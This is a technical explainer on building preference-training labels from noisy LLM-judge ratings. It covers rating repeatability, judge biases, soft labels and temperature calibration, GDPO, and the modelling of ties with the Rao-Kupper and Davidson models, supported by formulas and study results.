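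The effect also inflates the gaps between chosen and rejected responses. In the example with four responses, pairing the top-rated response with a random other one gives an average score gap of 0.97 but a true gap of 0.49. Pairing it with the lowest-rated response gives a score gap of 1.46 and a true gap of 0.73. Half of each score gap is error, but rejecting the lowest-rated response still gives a larger true gap.

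Noise can often change which response ranks first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored eight transcriptions of each of 39 tables, then rescored them all twice. The top-scoring transcription, or set of tied transcriptions, was the same all three times for only 16 tables (41%). When Landesberg had GPT-5 pick the best of four chatbot responses by score, its pick matched the reference in 31.6% of cases, compared with 25% for a random choice. However, much of that poor result comes from ties for the top score rather than reversals.

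### How repeatable are language-model ratings?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured random error by giving a judge the same input more than once. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. If a response's true quality is exactly a whole number, a rate of one in five implies e = 0.39, and the probability of a flip would be 33% at a gap of 0.25 and 3.5% at a gap of 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found even less consistency on MT-Bench questions. Its most reliable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

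In Yagubyan's 50 repeated ratings, the standard deviation for the same response was about 0.60 on a 10-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini together. The judges' average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points. With e = 0.60, single ratings would reverse the smaller gap 41% of the time and the larger gap 34% of the time. The Gaussian formula is only approximate here, because the judges gave whole numbers and most scores were close to the maximum of 10.

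Those judges ran at the default temperature, a setting (unrelated to T above) that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) set the temperature to zero, which should make the output repeatable, and had four judges rate ten models' answers to the opening questions of MT-Bench. Each judge rated every answer ten times. The table shows how often two answers to the same question changed order between runs.

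| Judge | Order changed | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.71% | 7.64 |

These rates include changes from a lead to a tie, so full reversals are rarer. If we ignore ties and treat all pairs as equally difficult, a judge whose single-run flip probability is p changes its verdict between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). Sonnet 4.6's rate of 14.71% then gives p = 8%, which is the flip probability for a true gap of twice e. Haiku 4.5's rate corresponds to a gap of nearly four times e.

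Real pairs vary widely in difficulty. In direct comparisons on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict never changed in 87.5% of cases, but in the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari also found that the models Gemini ranked in the top one, three and five stayed the same in every run, because errors on individual questions largely cancelled out. Individual labels in a preference dataset don't benefit from this cancelling.

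A newer language model can be a less consistent judge than an older one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had seven models judge the same pairs of answers twice, using questions from public preference datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 95.9% of its verdicts and GPT-4o 95.4%, while the five models from 2026 ranged from 90.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The study did not test ratings of single answers.

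### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts but agreed with the datasets' own labels on only about 76% of pairs. By the calculation above, that repeat rate allows for random error in about 1% of verdicts, so the other disagreements must have a different cause. Some of the labels are probably wrong, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge, but a judge can also make the same mistake every time.

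A bias of this kind adds a constant to the formula. If it favours the worse response by b points, the flip probability becomes

P(flip) = Φ(−(d − b) / (e√2)).

Suppose the better response leads by 0.25 in true quality, but the judge adds 0.5 to the other response's score for its length. With e = 0.5, a single rating reverses the label 64% of the time. Averaging 16 ratings raises this to 92%, because it removes the random errors that sometimes offset the bias. Sunkavalli notes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise.

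Having the same judge rate each essay repeatedly would only modestly reduce the share of reversed labels. The essays were scored from 0 to 1,000. Among essays on the same topic, the variance in quality that the judges agreed on was 13,716. Each judge's lasting disagreement with the others about particular essays added 3,471, and random variation between runs added 1,877. If we treat the judges' shared opinion as the truth, the arctan formula gives a reversal rate of 17.8% of pairs with one rating per essay and 14.8% with unlimited ratings by the same judge. Even the shared opinion may be biased, since the judges' scores correlated only 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, although those contain errors too.

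Repeating the same prompt can also miss errors that aren't really biases toward any kind of response. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repetition keeps the wording of the instructions fixed, so it measures only the randomness of the output. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

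Position bias can change more verdicts than independent random errors could. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models compare answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. If each verdict were wrong independently with probability p, the winner would change with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The bias is much weaker in newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the models of 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

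Biases toward style have lasted longer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Length bias has reversed in some newer judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests penalised it, even when the padded answer was better.

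A rater can repeat its verdicts consistently and still get them wrong. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of these models repeated nearly every verdict, yet rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not account for the whole drop.

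Favouritism toward a judge's own model family is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average). For a judge with e = 0.5, a shift of 6.7 percentage points in an even contest corresponds to a bonus of about 0.12 rating points. That could decide a pair with a gap of 0.25 or less, but it would seldom reverse a gap of 1, such as the one between GPT-4's vitamin D answer and Falcon's.

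Newer models don't all favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that 8 favoured their own answers, 9 rated them more harshly, and 3 were close to neutral. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 at first appeared to rate its own work 0.86 points higher than others' work, but apparent self-preference of this kind disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

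Picking the top-rated response worsens bias in the same way it worsens random error. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when biases differ between candidates, the winner is partly selected for its bias. If a judge favors markdown and only some responses use it, those responses will be chosen more often than their quality justifies, no matter how many times the judge rates them.

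## How can scores be turned into probabilities instead of verdicts?

The threshold rule gives a pair with a gap of 0.25 the same kind of label as a pair with a gap of 3, although rater noise reverses the first far more often. A developer who wants to keep that difference can give each pair a probability, in four steps:

1. Subtract one rating from the other to get the score gap, d = s(y) − s(z).
2. Divide the gap by a temperature, T.
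3. Apply the logistic function to get p = σ(d/T).
4. Either draw a winner at random, with y winning with probability p, or keep p as a soft label.

At T = 1, GPT-4's answer in the vitamin D pair has a 0.73 probability of winning. A developer can draw a winner using that probability and record that answer as chosen, or store 0.73 alongside the two texts.

A soft label needs a loss with two terms. Write Δ for the reward gap r(y) − r(z), or in DPO for the difference between the two implicit rewards. The soft-label cross-entropy loss is

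−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

With p = 1, the second term disappears and the ordinary loss remains. For any other p, the loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, which means Δ = d/T. The temperature T therefore sets the target gap between the two rewards.

### Drawing a winner or keeping the probability

Drawing a label at random and using the soft label give the same expected loss. A drawn label gives a loss of −log σ(Δ) with probability p and −log σ(−Δ) with probability 1 − p, and the average of these is the soft-label loss. But random draws add variance. If p = 0.73 and the reward gap Δ is 1, a drawn label gives a loss of either 0.31 or 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.44, while the soft label always gives 0.58.

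Drawn labels and soft labels also give the same training steps on average. At a reward gap of 1, the model already predicts 0.73, so a soft label of 0.73 leaves the gap unchanged. A drawn label pushes the gap up with a gradient of size 0.27 when y wins and down with a gradient of size 0.73 when z wins. These pushes cancel over many similar pairs, but a large model can memorise the random winners. If the training software accepts only plain labels, a developer can get the exact soft-label loss by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with weights p and 1 − p.

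Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, generalise this to labels with any number of levels, such as "better", "slightly better" and "same". Each level stands for a number between 0 and 1, and the labels have to meet one condition:

E[label | prompt, y, z] = the share of the population that prefers y.

Suppose 80% of people prefer y and the only labels are 0, 0.5 and 1. Annotators meet the condition if they give a 1 in 60% of cases and a 0.5 in the other 40%, since the average label is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To make real annotators' labels meet the condition, Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

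All labels that meet the condition have the same expected loss, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. The proof then uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. When it is low, results on the training data are a better guide to results on new data. If one kind of label is the average of a noisier kind, the complexity with the averaged label is never higher. The exact probability is therefore at least as good as a label with several levels, which is at least as good as a random winner. The result also applies to DPO, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

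To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues had a strong reward model score the responses in a preference dataset of about 77,000 pairs. They converted the score gaps into probabilities and trained two small models on four versions of the labels, with five runs each. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models.

| Label | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
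| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Random winner | 76.7% | 82.4% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the four versions were within about half a point of each other. The "random winner" labels were also very noisy. The best models' average loss was about 0.57, which corresponds to a win probability of about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the drawn winners had the lower score. The experiment shows that keeping the probability as the label works better than drawing a winner from it, but it doesn't compare either method with the threshold rule.

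### Choosing the temperature

The best way to set T is to collect direct comparisons for some pairs that already have ratings, preferably from the people whose preferences matter. A logistic regression then predicts the winner from the score gap,

P(y wins) = σ(a·d),

and T = 1/a. The regression needs no intercept, because swapping y and z has to turn p into 1 − p. If all the pairs have the same gap, the fit reduces to T = d / log[w/(1 − w)], where w is the share of comparisons that the higher-rated response wins. If it wins 80% of the time at a gap of 1, T is 0.72.

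Results from Bansal and colleagues give a rough estimate of the temperature for one weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Excluding ties, its comparisons agreed with its ratings in 62% of pairs, with an average rating gap of about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. That implies a temperature of about 2.5, and a win probability of only 0.60 for a one-point gap.

Suppose the right temperature is 1. The table shows what other values do to a pair with a gap of 1.

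| Temperature used | Soft label | Reward gap at the minimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

In DPO, the difference between the two log-probability ratios has to reach d/(βT), so halving either the temperature T or β doubles the target. A developer who tunes β on benchmarks can therefore partly make up for a wrong temperature without noticing.

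A useful fit takes many comparisons. With 100 pairs whose scores differ by 1 and a true win probability of 0.73, the 95% interval for that probability is about 0.64–0.81. With 1,000 pairs, it narrows to 0.70–0.76.

A single temperature also assumes that a given score gap reflects an equally strong preference in every case. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods typically use one fixed scale for all examples, whatever the prompt, annotator or context. A one-point gap may reflect a clear preference between two answers to a factual question but only a slight one between two poems. With enough comparisons, a developer can check the assumption by fitting T separately for each type of prompt.

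A calibration fit can also become unreliable when the answers come from a different model. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, had a 27-billion-parameter model estimate the probability that a mathematical answer was correct. They adjusted its estimates with a two-parameter logistic fit on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used them as rewards to train a small policy. During training, they measured the expected calibration error, the average difference between the estimated probabilities and the share of correct answers. It was 0.141 with probabilities read from the model's next-word predictions and 0.074 with a specially trained output layer. Both versions had the same calibration procedure, so the fit alone did not make the first one reliable on the policy's own answers. Even the better version was overconfident on hard problems, where its estimates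 averaged 0.28 but only 17% of answers were correct. These were judgements of single answers, but a temperature fitted on one set of models and prompts could fail on another in the same way.

Ratings alone can order responses, but they can't determine the temperature without direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by hand. At T = 1, the score gaps from their reward model gave probabilities clustered near 1, even though UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 contain many weak preferences. They settled on T = 20/3, which put the most common probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 and also produced enough ties for another experiment. A pair that gets 0.65 at this temperature would get 0.98 at T = 1. Their soft labels rank pairs by strength of preference, but a label of 0.65 is not a measured share of people who preferred that response.

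A developer can also treat the temperature as a training setting. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) tried reward temperatures from 0.01 to 3.33 with UltraFeedback and used 0.01 by default. In the logistic formula, a temperature of 0.01 would make even a gap of 0.25 a practically certain win, so a developer who used it there would in effect be applying the threshold rule.

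### Counting the same noise twice

When a judge's ratings are noisy, the threshold label is already partly random, as in the Thurstone model. Drawing the winner from a comparison model adds more randomness.

If the true gap is 1 and each rating has an error of e = 0.5, the threshold rule picks the better response 92% of the time. Suppose a developer instead converts the noisy gap into a probability with T = 0.39, the temperature that matches this amount of error, and uses that probability to draw a winner. The better response then wins only 85% of the time, so the flip rate almost doubles, from 8% to 15%. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn a reward gap of about 1.7 instead of 2.5. Soft labels avoid the random draw, but they also average 0.85 over repeated ratings, so the learned gap still shrinks.

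Drawing winners makes sense when the scores have little noise, such as averages of many ratings or the output of a fixed reward model, and the aim is to imitate people's varied choices. It also makes sense in simulations, where researchers choose the true reward and test whether a method can recover it. With one or two ratings from an ordinary judge, drawing winners mostly adds errors.

A developer with noisy ratings may want a different probability, the chance that y is truly better given the observed gap. If true qualities are Gaussian with standard deviation t, this is

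Φ( d√λ / (e√2) ), where λ = t² / (t² + e²).

With t = e = 0.5, an observed gap of 1 gives a probability of 84%. Treating the observed gap as the true one would give 92%, which is too high because error tends to inflate large observed gaps.

A temperature T fitted on direct comparisons already accounts for rating noise, because noise makes score gaps less predictive of the winner and so raises the fitted T. But the fit holds only for ratings made in the same way. If a developer fits T on single ratings and then applies it to averages of four ratings, the probabilities will be too close to one half.

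### Votes, repeated runs and token probabilities

When several people judge the same pair, the share who prefer y can be the soft label, instead of a probability computed from the score gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model this way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats the shares as the target, whereas the usual approach treats disagreement as noise around one correct answer. It evaluates models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the observed share.

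A share based on only a few votes is a rough estimate. If 70% of people prefer y, three random voters will all choose y 34% of the time and produce a label of 1. Labels from three votes still average 0.7, so they meet Liu and colleagues' condition.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get a probability from a language-model judge. A developer can ask the judge the same question repeatedly and average the verdicts, ask it for a numerical preference, or read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Repetition doesn't reveal errors that a judge makes every time, so a very consistent judge such as GPT-6.1 Sol would give labels near 0 or 1 even where it was wrong.

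Reading the answer probabilities takes only one query for each order of the responses. If the judge rates the responses separately, we can combine its probabilities for each score into a preference probability. Suppose it gives y a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, and gives z a 3 with probability 0.4 and a 4 with probability 0.6. If the two ratings are independent, y scores higher with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58, and they tie with probability 0.42. Counting a tie as half a win gives y a preference probability of 0.79. Applying the threshold rule to the most likely scores, both 4, would give a tie. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a reward model around the same idea, using a grid with a probability for each pair of ratings.

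*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested this calculation with judges from 2024. Compared with using the most likely scores, the calculation reduced squared error on RewardBench from 0.118 to 0.096 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.161 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first removed much of the useful information from its probabilities. When GPT-4o compared two responses directly, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a model has written an argument for one response, it is almost certain to choose that response, so the probability no longer reflects how close the decision was.

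### Geometric-averaged preference optimization

In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues argue that soft-label cross-entropy is a poor way to train a policy. Their alternative replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both. The chosen response's π(y) becomes π(y)^p · π(z)^(1−p), and the rejected response's π(z) becomes π(y)^(1−p) · π(z)^p. They make the same change to the reference policy and leave out the normalising constants, which are hard to estimate. Taking the difference of the logarithms leaves a factor of p − (1 − p), so the DPO loss becomes

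−log σ( (2p − 1)Δ ).

The method is called GDPO. The table compares how strongly three losses push the policy toward y when p = 0.73.

| Current Δ | Ordinary DPO | Soft-label cross-entropy | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.09 |

The two soft-label methods start with the same gradient. Under cross-entropy, the gradient falls to zero at Δ = 1, where the policy's prediction matches the label, and reverses beyond that point. GDPO keeps widening the gap without limit for any label above one half, as ordinary DPO does. Its soft label therefore weights the pair rather than giving the policy a probability to match.

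Furuta and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with a simulation of 100 possible actions and a known reward. Most of the 500,000 training examples came from two clusters, one of them in a low-reward region. The policy trained with cross-entropy matched the data closely, but its most likely action had a low reward. The policies trained with DPO and GDPO put more probability on high-reward actions. If a system always produces its most likely answer, ranking the best answer first matters more than keeping the probabilities accurate.

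In the main experiments, the researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on four datasets. The soft labels came from the probabilities that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of the pair. Most of these labels in the existing datasets were close to one half or above 0.95, so they created new pairs with more labels in between. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat those of PaLM 2-L.

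| Dataset | DPO | Soft-label cross-entropy | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

GDPO led DPO by 2.3 to 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 points on the original pairs of the first three datasets. Cross-entropy did worst on the plans. The difference was larger against plans by GPT-4, where cross-entropy won 35.7% of comparisons, DPO won 66.2% and GDPO won 72.4%. The ranking on the plans was the same for two open models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B.

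PaLM 2-L provided the labels, judged the results and helped select the final version of each model, so the gains partly reflect how well each method learned PaLM 2-L's preferences. The researchers also trained only one model per setting. They compared PaLM 2-L's judgments of the plans with people's, and the two agreed 81.3% of the time.

Cross-entropy had the best average accuracy of the three methods at predicting preferences. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to between 61% and 67% when the test pairs included responses by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which were absent from training. Cross-entropy is therefore a reasonable loss for a reward model, which is trained to predict preferences, even if GDPO is better for training a policy directly.

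### Later tests of soft labels

More recent experiments have found smaller or less consistent benefits. Kim and colleagues shift each soft label against the policy's current preference by √(ρp(1 − p)), where p is the label and ρ sets the strength of the shift. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.73 becomes 0.59 if the policy favours y and 0.87 if it favours z. The shift discourages the policy from becoming confident about close pairs, because it is largest for uncertain labels and zero for labels of 0 or 1.

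They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback pairs, using probabilities from a reward model that also served as one of the two judges. Without added label noise, the mildest version of the method, with ρ = 0.008, beat the dataset's chosen response 32.6% of the time according to the reward model, compared with 29.8% for DPO. GPT-4o-mini, the more independent judge, put DPO slightly ahead, 43.8% to 43.2%. With ρ = 0.1, the method did worse than DPO according to both judges.

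Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, tested whether it matters which pair gets which probability. They trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and other sources. Some models learned from plain labels and others from soft labels, which were probabilities that never reversed the winner. The soft-label models used either each pair's own label, labels shuffled among pairs in the same group, or the group's average label for every pair in it.

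With the Bradley-Terry loss, all three versions were within 0.1 percentage points of the plain labels in accuracy, but their reward gaps differed. The gaps averaged 90% of those from plain labels when each probability stayed with its own pair, 82% after shuffling, and 83% with group averages. With four other losses, accuracy also stayed within one point of plain labels, and the correctly placed probabilities again preserved the largest gaps.

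This seems to conflict with the four-to-five-point advantage Liu and colleagues found for exact probabilities. But their weakest labels were random draws, many of which contradicted the scores, while Lin and colleagues' plain labels always kept the preferred response as the winner. Most of the advantage may therefore have come from avoiding random winners, and little from including the strength of each preference in the labels. The evidence is indirect, because Lin and colleagues' probabilities came from a model that used text features, not from ratings, and the two studies used different reward models and tests.

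## What should be done with ties?

The threshold rule gives no label to two responses with equal scores, and most developers avoid such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar quality, while Qwen2's kept only the best and worst of several responses. They consider discarding such pairs wasteful, because the judgements were expensive to collect.

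### How common are ties?

UltraFeedback allows 383,802 pairs (63,967 × 6), but Cui and colleagues report only 340,025 in UltraRM's training data, about 11% fewer, and don't explain the gap. Ties between average ratings are the most likely reason, though failed ratings may account for part of it. Tie rates are very different with other judges and scales: 14.7% for the whole-number ratings in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and 59.8% for GPT-5's separate scores in Landesberg's test.

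Some tied pairs enter the training data with one answer labelled as preferred. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Hugging Face's version of UltraFeedback. A user asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both answers say ballet and describe her as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, but one adds "Confidence: 95%". GPT-4 scored both answers 8.5, yet the dataset marks the one with the confidence statement as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on this pair therefore rewards little except stating a confidence level.

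The chosen and rejected responses can have the same score because Hugging Face drew the rejected response at random from the three that weren't chosen. If two of the four responses share the top score, the draw picks the other top-scoring response a third of the time. Argilla's recipe avoids this by requiring the rejected response to have a lower average.

### Options for a tied pair

Dropping a tied pair avoids giving it a wrong label, but then nothing in the data stops the policy from developing a strong preference between two equally good responses.

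Breaking a tie arbitrarily adds only noise if the responses are equally good. A coin toss at least favours no particular kind of response. A fixed rule can be worse. If the software always picks the first of two equal responses, and the list always starts with the same model, every tie is recorded as a preference for that model's style.

A finer score or a second judgement turns the tie into an ordinary preference pair. This helps when the responses really differ in quality, as they often did when GPT-5 compared responses it had scored equally. Otherwise the extra judging only produces a random preference.

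If a tie gets a soft label of one half, the loss is smallest when the reward gap, Δ, is 0. Including the pair in both orders has the same effect, but the tie then counts twice as much as an ordinary pair unless each copy has half the usual weight.

In DPO, a reward gap of zero doesn't make the two responses equally probable. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO policy satisfies

π(y)/π(z) = [π₀(y)/π₀(z)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β),

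where p is the true probability that y wins. For a tie, p is one half and the last factor is 1, so the policy should keep the reference policy's ratio. If the reference policy is three times as likely to write the answer with the confidence statement, a policy that fits the tie perfectly will be too. A tie can stop DPO from adding a new preference, but it can't remove one that the model already had. A separate reward model has no such baseline and simply learns to give both responses the same reward.

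### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

A developer can also treat a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability. Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model do this. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967,

P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + ν exp(r(z))] = σ(Δ − α),

P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − α) − σ(−Δ − α), where ν = exp(α).

Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, α. When α = 0 (ν = 1), the model allows no ties and reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

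If ratings have Gumbel errors of scale T and the true gap is d, the threshold rule with a minimum gap m picks y with probability σ((d − m)/T). This is the Rao-Kupper model with Δ = d/T and α = m/T, except that the rule discards ties.

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / D,

P(tie) = 2η √[exp(r(y)) exp(r(z))] / D,

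where D = exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)) + 2η √[exp(r(y)) exp(r(z))]. The tie parameter η is at least 0, and η = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Whatever its value, y's odds of winning against z, with ties left out, are exp(Δ), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't preserve these odds.

Equally good responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in the Rao-Kupper model and η/(1 + η) in Davidson's. Chen and colleagues assumed that such responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 (α = 1.10) and η = 1. In the Rao-Kupper model with a reward gap of 1 in favor of y, y then wins with probability σ(1 − 1.10) = 0.475, z wins with probability σ(−1 − 1.10) = 0.109, and they tie with probability 0.415.

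| Reward gap | Tie, Rao-Kupper | y wins, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Davidson | y wins, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly as the gap grows. It is still one in five at a gap of 4, so the model suits judges who often declare a tie even when one response is clearly better.

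Either model can replace the Bradley-Terry formula in the DPO loss. The next table shows how strongly each treatment of a tied pair pushes the policy toward y. A negative number is a push toward z.

| Treatment | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Label y as the winner | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Label it one half | 0 | −0.23 |
| Rao-Kupper tie (ν = 3) | 0 | −0.37 |
| Davidson tie (η = 1) | 0 | −0.12 |

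The last three treatments pull the gap back to zero and differ only in strength. They have no effect at the start of DPO, because the policy equals the reference policy and every gap is already zero. Their effect begins once training on the ordinary pairs has changed the policy.

### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model, BLOOMZ-mt, translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a "tied" pair, recording the higher-scoring one as the winner. They had no scores for the summaries, so they trained a model with DPO and, for each prompt, took the pair with the smallest reward gap as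 the tie.

Adding the ties to ordinary DPO as wins and losses made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy, so using a tiny score difference to break a tie was worse than dropping the pair. Adding them with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss instead matched the performance of DPO on clear pairs alone and kept the policy closer to the reference policy.

On new pairs of tied translations, DPO trained only on clear pairs with β = 0.1 gave reward gaps that averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. Many of the gaps were therefore large enough to put the model's probability that one translation was better close to 1. The standard deviation was 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper loss and 2.0 with the Davidson loss. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO lowered it to 4.8 but made the translations worse.

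In the version published at NeurIPS, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. For the mathematics test, Chen defines a tie in the conference slides as two randomly chosen solutions to a problem that the model solved in all eight attempts. Both solutions are correct, so training should not make either less likely. Chen attributes the gain to better preservation of correct answers.

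Guo and colleagues' method, tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization (TODO), uses the Rao-Kupper model with α = 0.5, which gives two equally good responses about a one-in-four chance of tying. They trained two models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, counting responses with equal scores as ties and varying the share of ties from 0% to 30%. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

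| Share of ties | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, TODO | Six academic tests, DPO | Six academic tests, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 65.6% | 67.4% |

TODO beat DPO in every row, but its lead on MT-Bench was largest when the data contained no ties. Without ties, the two methods differ only in α, which makes TODO keep training on pairs that DPO would treat as nearly learned. Most of the MT-Bench gain therefore can't come from learning about ties. Adding ties lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score under both methods, possibly because each tie replaced a clear pair. With Llama 3-8B, TODO's score instead rose from 6.74 without ties to 6.91 with 20% ties, then fell to about DPO's level at 30%.

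Ties that people declare may be more useful than ties inferred from equal scores. Guo and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. When 17% of those pairs were ties, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. With 20% equal-score ties from UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction one would expect if many equal-score pairs are not real ties.

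### The bias from ignoring ties

Many datasets force judges to pick a winner even when they see no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what this does to a reward model. They assume that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns the gap

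Δ + log{ [2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−Δ)] / [1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−Δ)] }.

For positive Δ, the second term is negative, so the learned gap is too small. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 is learned as 0.77. The error never exceeds log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 for ν = 3.

The threshold rule drops ties instead of breaking them, which can bias the estimated gap. If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and the developer discards their ties, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.47, because only the more decisive judgements remain. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties causes no bias.

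| Judges follow | Ties broken at random | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper (ν = 3) | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Davidson (η = 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

So the size and even the direction of the bias depend on which model describes the judges. The learned reward never reverses the order of two responses in any of the four cases. A reward model trained on randomly broken ties also predicts forced choices correctly, so its gaps are too small only relative to the scale of the assumed tie model.

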